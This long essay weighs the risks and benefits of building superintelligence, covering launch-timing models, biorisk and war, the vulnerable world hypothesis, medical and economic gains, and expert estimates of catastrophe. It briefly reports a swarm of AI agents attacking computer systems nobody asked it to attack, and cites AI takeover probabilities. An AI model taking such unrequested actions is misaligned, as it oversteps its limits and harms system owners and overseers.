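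One argument that superintelligence would protect humanity is that every year without it adds a little state risk, whereas building it means taking a single large risk. If that goes well, the superintelligence prevents the other catastrophes, so the state risks stop accumulating. Even a dangerous gamble can be better than waiting forever, because a small yearly risk that never falls will eventually destroy humanity. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000.

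This shows only that people should risk building superintelligence at some point. Waiting also gives researchers time to make it safer, so the best date depends on which changes faster, the risk from superintelligence or the other existential risks.

### How long would it be best to wait?

In 2021 the physicist Damon Binder published a simple model of this trade-off. Let b be the background hazard, the chance per year that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity. Let r be the chance that a superintelligence would destroy humanity if launched now, and suppose that safety research reduces r by a fraction s each year. Humanity gets a good future only if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well. For a launch after t years, the chance of both is e^(−bt) × (1 − r), where r is the risk at launch.

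Waiting slightly longer reduces this chance at a relative rate of b, because something else may go wrong first. It also makes the launch safer, which raises the chance at a relative rate of s × r/(1 − r). People should wait while the gain is larger than the loss, and launch when the two are equal:

r/(1 − r) = b/s

With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and AI risk falling by 10 per cent a year, b/s is 0.01, so the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, that takes about 30 years. If the background hazard is ten times higher, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 9 per cent, which takes eight years. The table also includes a much lower background hazard.

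| Background hazard per year | AI risk at the best launch date | Wait, starting from 20% AI risk | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |

Launching immediately would give an 80 per cent chance in every row. Waiting is therefore very valuable when the world is otherwise fairly safe, but much less so when it is dangerous.

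In the model, safety research could also backfire. A government that fears for its own survival might face a hazard of 1 per cent a year when humanity as a whole faces only 0.1 per cent. It would launch once the risk from launching fell to 9 per cent, though humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 12 per cent to 8 per cent, the government would launch when it would otherwise have waited.

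Binder's model makes strong assumptions. It treats all good futures as equally good and leaves out deaths from ordinary causes during the wait. It also assumes that a successful superintelligence removes the whole background hazard. If it would remove only half, only that half belongs in b, because people would face the other half whether or not they launched it. The argument that humanity must eventually gamble depends on b never falling towards zero by other means. Better vaccines or a lasting peace, for example, would lower b and allow people to wait longer.

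### Are the other risks large enough?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the AI risk that delaying superintelligence would remove with the other existential risks that delay would add. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Based on Toby Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other state risks added about 0.003 per cent a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even if safety research were 100 times less effective than McAleese guessed, delay would still remove more risk than it added.

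The case for hurrying is stronger if it includes dangerous technologies that don't exist yet, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese put the risk from these at about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's estimate for AI. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1 per cent a year, about the same as the hazard in Binder's example. So the protective value of superintelligence depends mostly on its use against other new technologies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly matter, and if Ord's estimates are right, neither does the direct risk of extinction from nuclear war.

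These estimates may leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step between a star and such a civilization must be very hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something probably destroys most civilizations at about this stage. A rogue AI that spreads through space probably isn't the cause, because we would see that too. This suggests that the other risks are larger than they look. But the hard step may be behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. The argument makes the low estimates less certain, but it is too weak to replace them.

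*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument for speed. If humanity must pass through a dangerous level of technology before reaching a safe one, moving faster means spending fewer years in danger, which lowers the total state risk. Returning the world to its condition in 1924 would make life safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

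This result doesn't show that people should speed up AI, because it applies when every relevant technology speeds up together, and defences might not keep up if only AI is pushed forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also found that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. If an experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, doing it sooner doesn't change that chance, though the risk can be avoided by never doing the experiment.

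### Should AI come before nanotechnology?

The order in which two dangerous technologies arrive can matter more than when they arrive. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI should come before nanotechnology, because success with AI would help people deal with nanotechnology but not the other way round.

Suppose that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity and AI a 20 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. If AI comes first and a successful AI removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 per cent. The main flaw in this plan, as McAleese points out, is that bringing AI forward leaves less time to make it safe. If the hurry raises the AI risk from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 70 per cent, which is worse than in the original order. In this example, putting AI first helps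 only if the AI risk stays below 28 per cent.

People could get the better order, with superintelligence arriving before nanotechnology, by slowing nanotechnology down instead of hurrying superintelligence. Bostrom calls the general policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones differential technological development. Yudkowsky doubted that people could delay technologies much, because slowing one down takes broad agreement, while a single well-funded group can speed one up.

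The test doesn't always favour AI. Enhanced humans might be better at making AI safe, which McAleese counts as a reason to delay AI until they exist. But they might also build AI sooner, and they would probably arrive too late.

Biology is a more urgent case than nanotechnology because scientists can already alter pathogens. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) argues that one capable and determined person with a biological weapon could make superintelligence irrelevant by acting before it arrives. Sotos adds that computing breakthroughs on the way to superintelligence could make such an attack more likely.

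### How would it protect people?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found that five speakers made six versions of the claim that superintelligence would solve humanity's existential threats. They argue that these threats exist and that a superintelligence could deal with them. But governments and companies would also have to use that ability in the right way.

A superintelligent AI could lower the risk from pandemics by recognizing a new disease early and designing a vaccine within days. People would still have to make and distribute the vaccine, and a fast enough pathogen might spread first.

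The risk of war is harder to lower because war comes from conflicts between people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at most intellectual tasks, could promote peace. It could help inspectors monitor arms control agreements, make it easier for states to commit to a promise, and give leaders advice less distorted by fear or anger. Rapid economic growth might also leave states with less to fight over. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of this century's existential risk, mostly because war and the fear of it make other dangers worse.

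A superintelligence could also end the nuclear threat by force. In 2003, Bostrom listed weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" among a superintelligence's likely inventions. A country that expected an enemy to get such weapons would have a strong reason to attack before they were ready.

Finally, the first superintelligence could protect people from later, more dangerous ones by stopping anyone from building them. Otherwise, people would face a new risk with every system, not just the first.

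### Would AI raise the same risks first?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop, though it is unclear by how much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. On eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, the novices with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

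Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and the results there were more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, found that access to AI did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed a series of hands-on tasks. After seeing the results, most forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made outbreak. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

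In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. NTI reports that leading models now outperform human experts on one virology test. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that substantial AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Most such epidemics would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so these figures can't be used directly as Binder's b.

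The evidence about war is mostly argument, because nobody has fought a war over superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence with no gaps. Either would let a country strike first without fearing retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that wrongly believes its weapons are about to become useless may still be quick to fire in a crisis. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

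*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter their rivals from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project. This might discourage a race, but an attack on a rival's computers could also start the war it was meant to prevent. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) models the race as a game in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. Under ordinary investment theory, such uncertainty is a reason to wait, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Individual countries may therefore be unwilling to wait until Binder's best launch date.

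If AI makes pandemics or war more likely, b in the formula rises and the best launch date comes sooner. But AI progress caused the increase, so slowing that progress would lower b again. The higher risk is a reason to hurry only for someone who can speed up superintelligence but can't slow down the weaker systems that come before it.

### Protection and the vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. If anyone could have built one from common materials, governments could hardly have stopped every angry or deranged person from destroying a city. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce something that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people change how they govern the world.

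Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes three features of the present world that would have to change if the hypothesis is true. Governments can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. Nielsen treats the hypothesis as an open question and contrasts it with a "friendly world" in which no technology capable of destroying civilization exists.

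If the world is vulnerable, a superintelligence might protect it through surveillance. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software checking the recordings for signs of dangerous work. Such a system could stop a lone bioterrorist, but it would also give whoever controlled it enough power to stop any opposition. A permanent dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe, so r should include its probability even if the AI obeys its owners perfectly. Making AI more obedient would not reduce this part of the risk, and might increase it.

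Surveillance can be narrow. For example, governments could require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which would interfere with very few people. Narrow surveillance works only while dangerous projects need a few things that governments can control. If someone could cause a global catastrophe with a home computer and ordinary chemicals, preventing it would require much closer surveillance.

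### Would an aligned AI make people safe?

Researchers call an AI aligned if it pursues the goals that its makers or users intend. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment would not make superintelligence safe, because the knowledge that lets it cure diseases would also let it create them. One aligned system might refuse to help a terrorist, but militaries and other groups would build systems with different rules. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that he could spend a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to be much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

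Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the end of the world in the 1990s. It had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill millions of people, by one historian's account, but its attacks killed only dozens because it used its weapons badly. AI could give such groups the competence they usually lack. Nielsen also thinks alignment research hastens the danger. Training chatbots to be polite and helpful made them successful products, and that success attracted the money for a race to superintelligence.

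This objection is strongest if many groups control superintelligent systems. Some of the danger then becomes a state risk that continues as long as those groups exist. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue that catastrophes from AI could happen long after people first build AGI, and that alignment alone would remove only one of the five kinds they discuss. If a single group controlled the only superintelligence, it could prevent most misuse by others, but everyone would then depend on that group.

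The main reply is that people can build the defences first. Screening DNA orders and monitoring for new diseases don't require a superintelligence or a world government. The software developer Vitalik Buterin calls for this kind of work, which he calls d/acc, short for defensive or decentralized acceleration. GovAI's estimate also assumes that nobody takes further precautions, and the same study found that precautions could significantly lower the risk.

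Nielsen supports such work but doesn't see a complete path to its success. Societies usually fix the problems of a new technology after the first accidents, and superintelligence might bring dangerous discoveries too quickly for that. Attack can also be much easier than defence, as with nuclear weapons. The reply is more convincing for pandemics, where people already know roughly what to defend against, than for weapons nobody has imagined yet.

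## How good could a future with superintelligence be?

Optimists expect superintelligence to end most disease and poverty, improve the way people govern themselves and allow expansion into the rest of the galaxy. By late 2026 AI had helped to solve open problems in mathematics, but in medicine it was mostly speeding up scientists' desk work. There is also the philosophical worry that a civilization could survive, grow rich and satisfy nearly everyone in it, yet achieve only a small part of what was possible.

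### Health and long life

The best-known optimistic forecast is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he admits that such forecasts can sound like propaganda when AI companies make them. The essay is about "powerful AI", which is less capable than superintelligence. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for weeks, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

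Amodei lists several things that could limit how much extra intelligence helps. Cells grow at their own pace, some data doesn't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow people down. Biology has most of these problems, but he still expects powerful AI to speed it up about tenfold. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

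At ten times the speed, the next 50 to 100 years of biology would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei expects that in that time AI will help people prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He doubts a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and often depend on earlier ones.

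His boldest prediction is that the human lifespan would double to about 150 years. He argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. The trend is weak evidence, because much of the earlier gain came from preventing the deaths of children, which does not slow ageing. Some drugs provide better evidence, because they lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, though they may not do the same for people.

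Drug testing is the most obvious obstacle. In 2024 Amodei thought a very effective drug could get through in about a year, since regulators had approved COVID vaccines in nine months. By June 2026 he was more worried. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European system, and predicts that AI will overload that system unless governments reform it. At that speed, a drug would have to enter the system within two or three years to reach patients within ten.

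Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still forecasts 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases. But it also calls on companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

### Wealth, government and space

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty, because economies depend on governments and institutions as well as inventions. His "dream scenario" is for developing countries to grow by 20 per cent a year, twice the rate that the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. If income per person in sub-Saharan Africa grew that fast, it would rise from about $2,000 now to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's level today.

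Extra money helps the poorest people most. Rudolf and Florence compared 142 countries and found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income (a correlation of 0.79), so going from $2,000 to $4,000 is associated with the same increase in satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $100,000. The correlation doesn't show that money causes the satisfaction, but it suggests that runaway growth in rich countries would add less to human welfare than the growth figures imply.

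AI might also help people make decisions together. Rudolf and Florence imagine AI agents negotiating agreements that people would never have had time to negotiate themselves. Countries sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win, so a reliable simulation of the war could let them accept the likely result without fighting. Both sides would have to trust the simulation, though, and be able to hold each other to the deal. Within countries, Amodei suggests that AI could make court decisions more consistent, help citizens find compromises and make sure people receive the public services they are entitled to.

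However, he sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will advance peace and democracy in the way he thinks it will advance health. Unlike diseases, hostile governments can use AI themselves, and it would be very useful for propaganda and surveillance.

Amodei mostly avoids discussing space settlement because it makes people think of science fiction. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers settlement feasible and even likely if humanity survives. If AI causes an industrial explosion, settlement could begin within years or decades. The essay estimates that our civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies. For someone who takes the impersonal view, nearly all of the upside comes from space settlement.

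### Would life still have meaning?

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that all of this goes well and asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do practically anything and society is well governed. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since plenty of people without jobs live happily. The harder problem is that many leisure activities would lose their point too. For example, a pill could keep people fit without exercise, and a device might put knowledge straight into their brains without study.

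Bostrom answers that a good deal would remain. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes also depend on who carries them out. If a woman wants her son to visit her, a robot can't do it for him. People would mostly lose the purpose that comes from solving urgent problems nobody else can solve.

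Amodei similarly argues that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to trouble them much. Rudolf and Florence look for evidence in groups that already had nearly everything they needed, such as the Victorian upper class and visitors to Burning Man. They concede that such groups can develop vicious contests for status, and that hardship gives many lives meaning. But these examples only show how people live without having to earn money. The Victorian rich still had diseases to cure and laws to reform, so we can't learn much from their lives about a world with no problems left.

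Even if Bostrom is too optimistic, a loss of purpose would have to be severe to outweigh the end of most disease. It would make a good future less good, but that future would still be far better than extinction.

### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Amodei wrote that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. AI has begun to do this, helping to settle some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. This supports Amodei's view that a lack of intelligence is sometimes the main obstacle to progress. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because computers can check proofs and the research doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients.

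In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks like this, whose results are easy to check, and open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Protein design comes closer to medicine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced in November 2026 that general-purpose models could design proteins, a task that usually requires specialized models. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to five target proteins. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (about 11 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least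 one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, reported 19 per cent.

A success rate of 11 per cent is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. But binding is only an early step towards a drug. The drug must also reach the right part of the body, do little harm and improve the patient's health, and most drugs that enter human trials fail.

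Scientists report a real but much smaller gain than Amodei's factor of ten. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. If a 40-hour week's work now takes 33 hours, a scientist can do about 1.2 times as much. But the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and needed to check much of what AI produced. As AI makes the early stages of research easier, testing becomes the bottleneck. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) similarly found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

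Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimated what would happen if scientists used today's AI wherever it could help. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, AI could take over a median of 38 per cent of the hours in a research project. Even if AI did that work instantly, people would still have to do the other 62 per cent, so they could complete only about 1.6 times as many projects (1/0.62). Output would roughly double in the best-placed fields, such as statistics, and rise 16-fold if AI could do everything. Research would therefore speed up greatly only if AI could also do the last and hardest parts, including laboratory work. Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic led these three studies, and all three companies sell AI to scientists.

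Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the benefits more than AI's abilities do. They agree that AI will transform society, but criticize people who assume that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. They also criticize people who treat slow clinical trials as a fixed limit, because governments can change how trials work, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some tests. Their argument makes 5 to 10 years look too short for most of Amodei's medical predictions, unless regulators change quickly. The predicted advances could still come later, and a cure that takes 30 years would still be a very large benefit to a young person.

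### Could humanity survive and still miss most of the upside?

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophe may be the smaller part of the problem. He divides the expected value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be on average if humanity does avoid one, compared with the best future it could realistically achieve.

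Suppose that Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best possible future. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 per cent. Raising Flourishing to 100 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent even if the risk stayed the same, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill thinks that people neglect Flourishing more than Surviving, but that Flourishing is probably harder to improve.

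The low figure for Flourishing needs defending, because most people would expect a rich and peaceful civilization to be close to ideal. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom, without war or environmental damage, and animals suffer very little. It then lists ways even this world could have gone badly wrong.

A future that seems like a utopia could still be seriously flawed in how it treats digital minds, which might greatly outnumber humans. If people own them like software, that may be a vast injustice. If they get the vote, they may soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. People could also be wrong about what makes a life good. A future full of blissful minds with no friendships or knowledge would be nearly ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless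 if a good life requires more than that. On some moral views, the common-sense utopia is far too small. These mistakes might not bother the people living there, just as many people in past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

*No Easy Eutopia* illustrates the danger by treating the value of the future as several scores between 0 and 1 multiplied together, so a future has to do well on every factor to be worth close to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on each of five factors is worth 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1 and the other four stay at 0.9, the value falls to 0.07. If the five scores are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others is worth about 0.48.

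MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for moral views that would make a near-best future easier to reach. On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, so a perfect civilization that filled the Milky Way but went no further would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Other views put an upper limit on how good the future can be, which should make it easier to get close to the best. But if such a view counts good and bad things separately, a tiny amount of bad can prevent this. In one version, using one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad is enough to keep the future below half of its potential value. The two find only a small group of views that are easier to satisfy, and consider those implausible for other reasons.

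A superintelligence that spares humanity doesn't guarantee the best future, so this argument doesn't necessarily favour gambling on superintelligence. It would if the choice were between an ordinary pleasant future worth less than half of the best one and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. In the earlier example, a good future worth 1,000 gave a risk cutoff of 90 per cent. If 1,000 is the value of the best future, and a typical future with superintelligence achieves only an eighth of that, then G is 125 and the cutoff is 20 per cent. People without superintelligence could make the same moral mistakes, and if those mistakes reduce B and G by the same proportion, the cutoff doesn't change. The difficulty of achieving the best future therefore affects the gamble only if superintelligence changes humanity's chance of achieving it. Superintelligence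 might help people think more carefully about ethics, or it might let the first people who control it make their own values permanent.

### Objections to the narrow target

The numbers in the model are easy to dispute. It assumes the five scores are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about the others. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32. If the value of the future were the average of the scores instead of their product, it would typically be worth 1/2. The model shows how one mistake could ruin the future, but not how likely that is.

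*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the scores can't go below zero, although a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. Including such futures would lower the average and mean that survival isn't always better than extinction. The same review argues that MacAskill understates what follows from his reasoning. With hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth less than 10⁻²⁰ of the best, and work on survival would hardly matter compared with work on improving the future. It seems more likely that something is wrong with multiplying so many factors than that preventing extinction is nearly pointless.

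The estimate also assumes that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best future, but people might, especially with AI to help them. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, a reply to a sceptical reader acknowledges that it is "still unclear" whether anyone can do much about this now.

A more basic objection is that most of the supposed losses aren't losses to anyone. On the person-affecting view, leaving other galaxies empty doesn't make the people in the common-sense utopia worse off. They have what most people today would want for themselves and their children. MacAskill's argument therefore matters much more on the impersonal view, though the mistreatment of digital minds would matter on either view if those minds existed.

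### Alignment, control and sharing the gains

All of these hopes depend to some extent on alignment, because none of them can be realized if a superintelligence kills everyone. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) says that his earlier essay described a world in which "the risks had been addressed". Some benefits require more trust in the AI than others. A computer can check a proof, and a trial can usually show whether a drug works, whatever the AI was trying to do. Nobody can run a trial of a hundred-year plan for governing a country, so people who followed one would have to rely on the AI having good goals.

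Even with perfect alignment, some medical benefits of superintelligence are hard to separate from danger. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of gene therapies that use modified viruses to deliver genes. Researchers who develop them want to control how well a virus infects human cells and escapes the immune system, as would someone designing a pandemic.

Medical progress is probably the benefit that depends least on who controls the AI. Even a dictator would want a cure for cancer, and many drugs are cheap to make once discovered. Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a lot of work by governments and charities.

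The value of the economic gains depends much more on how people share them. If AI does most work better and more cheaply than humans, the economy could grow very fast while most people lose their main source of income. If output grew tenfold while workers' share of it fell from 50 to 5 per cent, workers as a group would earn the same as before. Amodei fears that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and suggests paying people a basic income or giving everyone a stake in capital. The growth would make this affordable, but the owners of the AI would have to accept the taxes or be too weak to prevent them.

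Whether superintelligence improves government depends most on who controls it, because an AI that obeys its owners perfectly would also help them stay in power. In 2024, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and offer its benefits to countries that cooperated. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI companies themselves could use their products to "brainwash" users.

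The first decisions about who owns what in space could matter more than any later ones, because early settlers may claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach. That first division may also be permanent, unlike an unfair tax system, which voters can change after a few years. *No Easy Eutopia* warns that if whoever arrives first can keep what they find, a few people or companies could end up owning most of the resources. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive would avoid this, but much would then go to people who had no use for them or who used them to do harm.

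## How likely are the good and the catastrophic outcomes thought to be?

Most AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 expected advanced AI to turn out well. The typical respondent also gave advanced AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something about as bad. People with good records in short-term forecasting mostly give much lower figures, and some AI safety researchers give much higher ones. These estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

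### What counts as doom?

People often ask for someone's "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, without saying which catastrophe they mean. AI could kill everyone. It could take control and leave people alive but powerless, or a small group could use obedient AI to rule permanently. AI could also help cause a war or pandemic that kills a large part of humanity but leaves survivors who rebuild. Several well-known forecasts are about this last kind of disaster, which isn't an existential catastrophe because humanity recovers. Hardly any surveys include a separate question about futures full of suffering, which could be worse than extinction.

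The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates varied widely with the definition of catastrophe. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI arriving at 20 per cent. Takeover accounted for only 11 points of that 20, because he thought many people might survive one. The other 9 points came from causes such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same ten years at 46 per cent, the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for other mass deaths, and 15 for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

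Under the 36 per cent risk cutoff in the earlier example, building superintelligence would be justified if the risk were Christiano's 20 per cent, but not if it were his 46 per cent. The higher figure is the right one only for someone who thinks a permanent dystopia is about as bad as extinction.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of AI risk from Christiano (46 per cent), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Dario Amodei (10 to 25 per cent). These estimates may not refer to the same event. Bengio's was for the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Christiano is therefore not necessarily more pessimistic than the other two about any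 particular event.

Estimates also differ in how hard they assume people will try to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, but about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent it. A low estimate may therefore depend on precautions, so it isn't a reason to drop them.

### AI compared with the other threats

The best-known comparison is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described which way four of the risks had moved but gave no new figures.

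| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | No update |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | No update |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | No update |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 | No update |

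Ord thought the climate risk had fallen because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of the field's largest funder. For pandemics, COVID vaccines had been developed rapidly, but spending on preparation for the next outbreak was weak. AI systems had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and governments had begun to pay attention, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

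*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are only meant to show "the right order of magnitude". But his estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, and rounding can't explain a gap that large.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether discussion would bring people's predictions closer together. For five months, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the two groups were supposed to converge but didn't. The experts' final estimate of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters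 and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers.

The median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups thought extinction from nuclear war was less likely, at 0.55 and 0.074 per cent respectively. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 4 per cent compared with about 2 per cent.

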